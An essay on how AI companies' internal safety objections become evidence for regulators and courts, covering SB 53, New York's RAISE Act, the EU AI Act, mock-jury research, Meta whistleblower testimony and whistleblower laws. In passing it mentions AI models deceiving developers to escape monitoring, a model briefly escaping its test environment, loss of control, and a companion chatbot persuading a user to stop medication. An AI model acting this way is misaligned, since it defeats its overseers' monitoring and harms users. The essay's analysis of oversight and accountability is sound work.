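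Those questions bear directly on disputes like the one at Meta, where child-safety staff had objected to romantic characters under 18. But a company's lawyers usually write its answers, and they may describe an approval process carefully without saying who argued against the result. The FTC would learn more from the company's internal messages.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from its study of AI companions or brought a case based on it. This is not unusual, as its earlier study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and did not produce a report until September 2024. At that pace, the report on AI companions would come out in the middle of 2029, but the FTC can use what it learns in an enforcement case before then.

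### Records that new laws require in advance

A subpoena can only produce records that exist. Several new laws require AI companies to create some of them before anything goes wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they leave sensitive details out of the published version, they must keep the full version for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. A report written in three days will probably contain mistakes, but it will show what staff believed before the company had settled on an explanation, and a regulator can compare it with what executives said later.

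SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrow. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report most of its 80 incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI companion that persuades one user to stop taking her medicine falls far below that threshold.

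Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who compares a company's framework with what its staff did is likely to find advice that executives rejected. If the auditor writes it down, there will be an independent record of the dispute.

The European Commission has broader powers under the European Union's AI Act. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which for the most powerful models includes the results of evaluations and adversarial tests. The Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving incomplete or misleading answers. Giving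 the Commission the kind of response that Bonta describes might itself lead to a fine.

None of these duties expressly requires a company to record who objected to a launch. The documents will contain test results and final decisions, but a regulator will often still have to ask for the emails to learn what staff thought of them.

### How a broken framework becomes evidence of deception

Regulators can compare a developer's published framework with its internal records. Suppose the framework says that staff will monitor every test of a dangerous model around the clock. In May, an engineer writes to the head of research that nobody is monitoring the tests at night and asks to pause testing until someone is. The head of research refuses. In June, the company announces that it has followed its framework.

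The engineer's email helps to show that the June announcement was false, that a leader knew this beforehand, and that somebody had proposed a way to make it true. Without the framework, the email would record only a disagreement about staffing.

SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Internal dissent bears directly on that exception because it can show what an executive had been told. An executive who had heard nothing might reasonably have believed that night monitoring was in place, but the head of research could not easily claim that.

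An early dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. The group argued that even if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the accusation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

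If the wording is ambiguous, messages from before the release could help settle what the company thought it meant. Messages in which staff wrote that the framework required more safeguards would support Johnston's reading, especially if an executive agreed and released the model anyway. If staff had read the framework as OpenAI did, their messages would help the company.

Bonta's November complaint lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute on its cover, but not SB 53. He may still be able to use a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid. If a company's published framework promises to monitor tests around the clock, an engineer's email can easily show whether it did. A cautious company could avoid much of this risk by publishing a vaguer framework that promises only "appropriate" monitoring, which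 is almost impossible to breach.

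## Whether using dissent as evidence discourages it

An engineer's email about unmonitored tests can become a state's best evidence against her employer. Critics of using such records in court argue that because written warnings increase a company's liability, companies will study fewer risks, write less down or send more of their communications through lawyers. The critics say companies will then know less about their own products, which will become less safe.

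### Whether studying a risk increases liability

A warning can cost a company money, since it can prove that the company had notice of a danger and help a plaintiff win punitive damages as well as compensation. Like Gary Schwartz, the critic of the Pinto story, the economist W. Kip Viscusi believes that jurors also punish companies simply for weighing risks against costs.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on 489 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a vehicle. It kept the old design, and the courts awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation. After reading standard jury instructions, participants said whether they would add punitive damages and how much. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision,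 and 206 more people took part in a follow-up. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives these results:

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, like the court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, like the car safety regulator | No lower | $10 million |
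| Follow-up: a staff engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

In the original experiment, the redesign would have cost $4 million per life saved, more than either company's valuation of a life, so neither company's analysis justified it. The company that valued lives more highly faced the larger award. Viscusi suggests that participants treated its $3 million valuation as a figure their award had to exceed.

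The experiment supports the first step of the argument, with some qualifications. According to the original article's abstract, analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but in the scenarios Viscusi later described, it mainly made them larger. And 85 percent of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, so avoiding analysis offered little protection.

An ignored study by a staff engineer is the closest match to a safety memo. The rise from 85 to 89 percent could easily be chance, because the follow-up had only about 100 people in each group. The larger median award supports Viscusi's argument better. But a cost-benefit study that puts a price on human life may offend people in a way that a researcher's request for a delay does not. No version of the story included such a request.

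The participants also decided alone, on paper, without hearing a defence lawyer. In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research on punitive damages, including a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon, a party to the case, had partly funded the research.

Participants may also have been right about the valuations. By 2015 the Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million for safety decisions. At that figure, saving ten lives would have been worth $91 million, easily enough to justify the $40 million redesign.

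### Whether companies respond by learning less

Viscusi's main example of the second step is General Motors (GM). In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM over a fuel-tank fire, though the judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey had estimated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said a safer tank position would have cost $8.59.

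In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars, many of them for a faulty ignition switch that regulators blamed for 13 deaths. By then it was telling its officials to avoid the word "defect". A 315-page report that GM commissioned on the switch mentioned no safety study of it. Viscusi infers that carmakers had stopped analysing risks because of verdicts like the one in 1999. He may be right, but he relies mainly on the order of events, and a company can neglect safety studies for other reasons, including cost and inertia.

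The evidence from Meta is more direct, although it concerns virtual reality and social media, not generative AI. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing (*Hidden Harms*, 2025). Savage, who had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, said Meta had explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Sattizahn said Meta had ordered him to erase evidence about children in Germany, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. He also said Meta had demanded that he not collect data on emotional and psychological harm in future research, Fox News reported.

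According to Serino's report for PBS, Sattizahn and other researchers told Congress in a written statement that Meta's lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability". If so, the lawyers were doing what the deterrence argument predicts. Sattizahn also thanked five other current and former Meta researchers who had joined the disclosure (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Their involvement makes the account harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, although the researchers were acting together.

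Meta denied the allegations. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the researchers had selected examples to fit a "predetermined and false narrative" and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. That number is good evidence against any claim that Meta banned such research, but it does not rebut Savage's narrower claim, because a company can approve many studies and still keep particular questions out of them.

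A message shown to jurors in Oakland in August 2026 supports the researchers' view of the role of lawyers. In a 2023 chat, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical information about teenagers' safety from material going to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, MLex (2026) reported. Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency. If the employees were right, he could hardly act on a danger that the lawyers had removed from his briefing. This is some evidence for the last step of the argument, that companies which protect themselves this way make worse decisions about safety.

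Arturo Béjar's "don't ask, don't tell" testimony in the same trial was about children under 13 on Instagram, not about research. According to *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026), he said his own research had found "tens of thousands" of such children and that their presence was "common knowledge", but that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected under-13s. Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety.

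If Béjar was right, the federal children's privacy law gave Meta a reason not to ask whether users were under 13, because the law applies to a general-audience service when it has actual knowledge that a user is that young. But that incentive comes from the statute's wording, so it would exist even if no court ever admitted a staff warning as evidence.

Some good research also has little effect for reasons unrelated to liability. Fortune (2026) reported that Béjar said Meta's engineers had "very good ideas" for showing young people less content about eating disorders, but that internal review had reduced them to "a little pebble that didn’t make a difference".

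### When ignorance pays

Whether a company gains from not knowing about a fault depends on what it would do if it knew. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot has a fault that will injure people and cost the company $10 million in compensation. A test costs $100,000 and always finds the fault. If the company finds it and launches anyway, it will also pay $30 million in punitive damages. The table gives the average cost of each policy.

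| Policy | Repair costs $1 million | Repair costs $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Test and repair any fault | $0.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Test and launch regardless | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |

If the repair is cheap, the company saves money by testing, provided it acts on the result. The threat of punitive damages discourages testing only if the company expects to ignore what it finds. If the repair is expensive, the company does best by not testing, the case that worries Viscusi. Even then, a test might reveal a cheaper precaution, such as keeping the chatbot away from one topic.

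In the example, a company that never tests pays only compensation, but courts can be harsher. Failing to test can itself be negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. Someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it can also count as knowing it, a rule the U.S. Supreme Court applied to a patent dispute in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). If Savage's account is true, the instruction she received could be evidence of what Meta suspected.

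A written reason for a decision can also help the defence. Larkfield, for example, may be able to use its vice president's email about the repair to show what she believed when she launched. In Viscusi's follow-up, the explanation brought the median award back to $1 million.

The rules on missing records are a weaker reply. Deleting chats counted against Google in its case against Epic Games, but a judge cannot penalise a company for failing to keep a record that never existed. A careful executive may therefore prefer to discuss concerns by phone. Companies can't avoid written records entirely, though, because engineers need them to repair a model, and tests create them anyway, such as a spreadsheet of results from 200 chats.

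The deterrence argument is probably right about blunt opinions, which staff can easily keep to themselves, and about research that a company can avoid without harming its business. It is much less convincing about the tests a company needs to make its product work. Using warnings in court also gives executives more reason to take them seriously, a benefit the argument leaves out.

### A privilege for self-critical analysis

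One remedy would be to let companies keep honest self-criticism out of court. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' care. Companies have since asked for a general "self-critical analysis" privilege.

Federal courts have mostly refused to recognise a privilege for companies' self-critical analysis. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The Ninth Circuit ruled that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews, because companies already have good reasons to hold them, including avoiding lawsuits, and rarely expect them to stay confidential. In *Union Pacific Railroad v. Mower* (2000), where a railway was trying to stop a former employee from revealing confidential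 information, the same court noted that it had never recognised the privilege.

The Supreme Court has also doubted that disclosure silences people. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), it refused to shield professors' confidential assessments of colleagues from disclosure. It accepted that some professors might become less candid but thought others might support their opinions with specific examples. An AI safety researcher who expects a jury to read her memo might similarly replace "this is reckless" with a test result, which would improve the memo.

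A broad privilege would remove much of the evidence described so far, including Meta's research in New Mexico. Viscusi proposes narrower protection for cost-benefit studies that follow the government's method. If such a study found that a precaution cost more than it was worth, the company could show it to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. If the study favoured the precaution and the company still refused to take it, the study would not be protected.

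His proposal would protect a company that weighed the risk properly, but not one that ignored its own conclusion. However, it depends on an official method for valuing the harm. The government has one for road deaths, but none for a teenager's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The proposal also would not cover a researcher's warning that contains no cost-benefit calculation.

### Protected reports in aviation and medicine

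Aviation rules protect people who report mistakes more than they protect airlines. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous incidents to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

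Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, whose protection in lawsuits is less certain. After a fatal crash, families sought pilots' reports, and in 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to create a privilege for those reports.

A 2005 federal law goes further in medicine. It protects analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations, but leaves patients' ordinary medical records open to discovery, so a patient can still prove what happened to her.

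AI companies could adopt part of this model. An outside body could collect reports of near misses, such as a model that briefly escaped its test environment, and share the lessons with rivals without naming the company. This system would suit honest mistakes but would be poorly suited to executive overrides, which are deliberate and which the staff member wants a particular person to reconsider. A sensible law might protect the report but leave the executive's decision open to discovery.

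### A duty to record reasons

Another remedy is to require executives to write down why they rejected safety advice. At the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", a panel reviews it, and a senior manager issues a written decision.

At an AI company, a formal recommendation from safety staff could trigger the duty. This is the only one of the three remedies that would produce more evidence. Larkfield's vice president would have to write that she was launching because engineers had repaired the fault, and name the test that confirmed the repair. She might then discover that nobody had tested it. She could also no longer reject the advice by leaving the email unanswered.

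Lawyers would probably start drafting the reasons, and many would become a standard sentence about having "carefully considered all relevant factors". Managers might also pressure staff not to file anything formal. The duty would work best if staff could file without a manager's permission and the board received both documents. Anthropic already promises something similar for catastrophic risks.

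### Exit agreements

None of these remedies helps much if the person who objected is afraid to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The company said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity and released most of them from such promises. Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, also wrote to Altman in 2024 about the company's allegedly illegal restrictions, according to his office.

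An exit agreement generally cannot stop a former employee from answering a subpoena. But regulators and plaintiffs have to know whom to subpoena, and they often find out because somebody has already spoken.

### Whistleblower laws

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws left them unprotected, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

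| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
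| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Proposed |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | In force |

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, or to use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

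SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than it looks. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, a limit that Sayidali and colleagues criticize. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, for example by lying about its safety framework. Even so, it would probably not have covered Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's adult mode.

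Grassley's federal bill would protect many more warnings. An employee with a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific" danger could report it without having to identify a broken law, and companies could not force disputes over such reports into private arbitration. The bill would also let employees report a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger, which comes close to describing an ignored warning or a bad override.

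The bill has made little progress. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no step after its referral to a Senate committee the same day. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of early December, neither version appears to have become law, and it is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the amendment.

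Even some supporters of whistleblower protection put other measures first. The advocacy group ARI had signed a letter backing Grassley's bill. In September 2026, a coalition that included ARI told Senate leaders that binding standards and independent audits were the minimum, and listed whistleblower protection among "other important measures" (ARI 2026).

The EU directive requires the employer to show that a dismissal was not retaliation. It also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking it, which narrows the gap in protection for employees who report lawful but dangerous behaviour. But the danger must relate to an EU law that the directive covers, and the directive may not help an OpenAI employee in San Francisco.

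The gap is clearest for a product like Larkfield's, because the danger its researcher found may not break any specific law. In New York, he would have a good claim to protection. In California, SB 53 would not help him because Larkfield is not a frontier developer. The state's general whistleblower law might protect him, but only if he reasonably believed that Larkfield was breaking some law, such as the one against false advertising.

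Speaking to the press is even riskier, because SB 53 and Grassley's bill cover reports to the authorities and inside the company, but not to journalists. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring may therefore have had some protection for their emails to executives, but probably had none under SB 53 for anything they told the New York Times.
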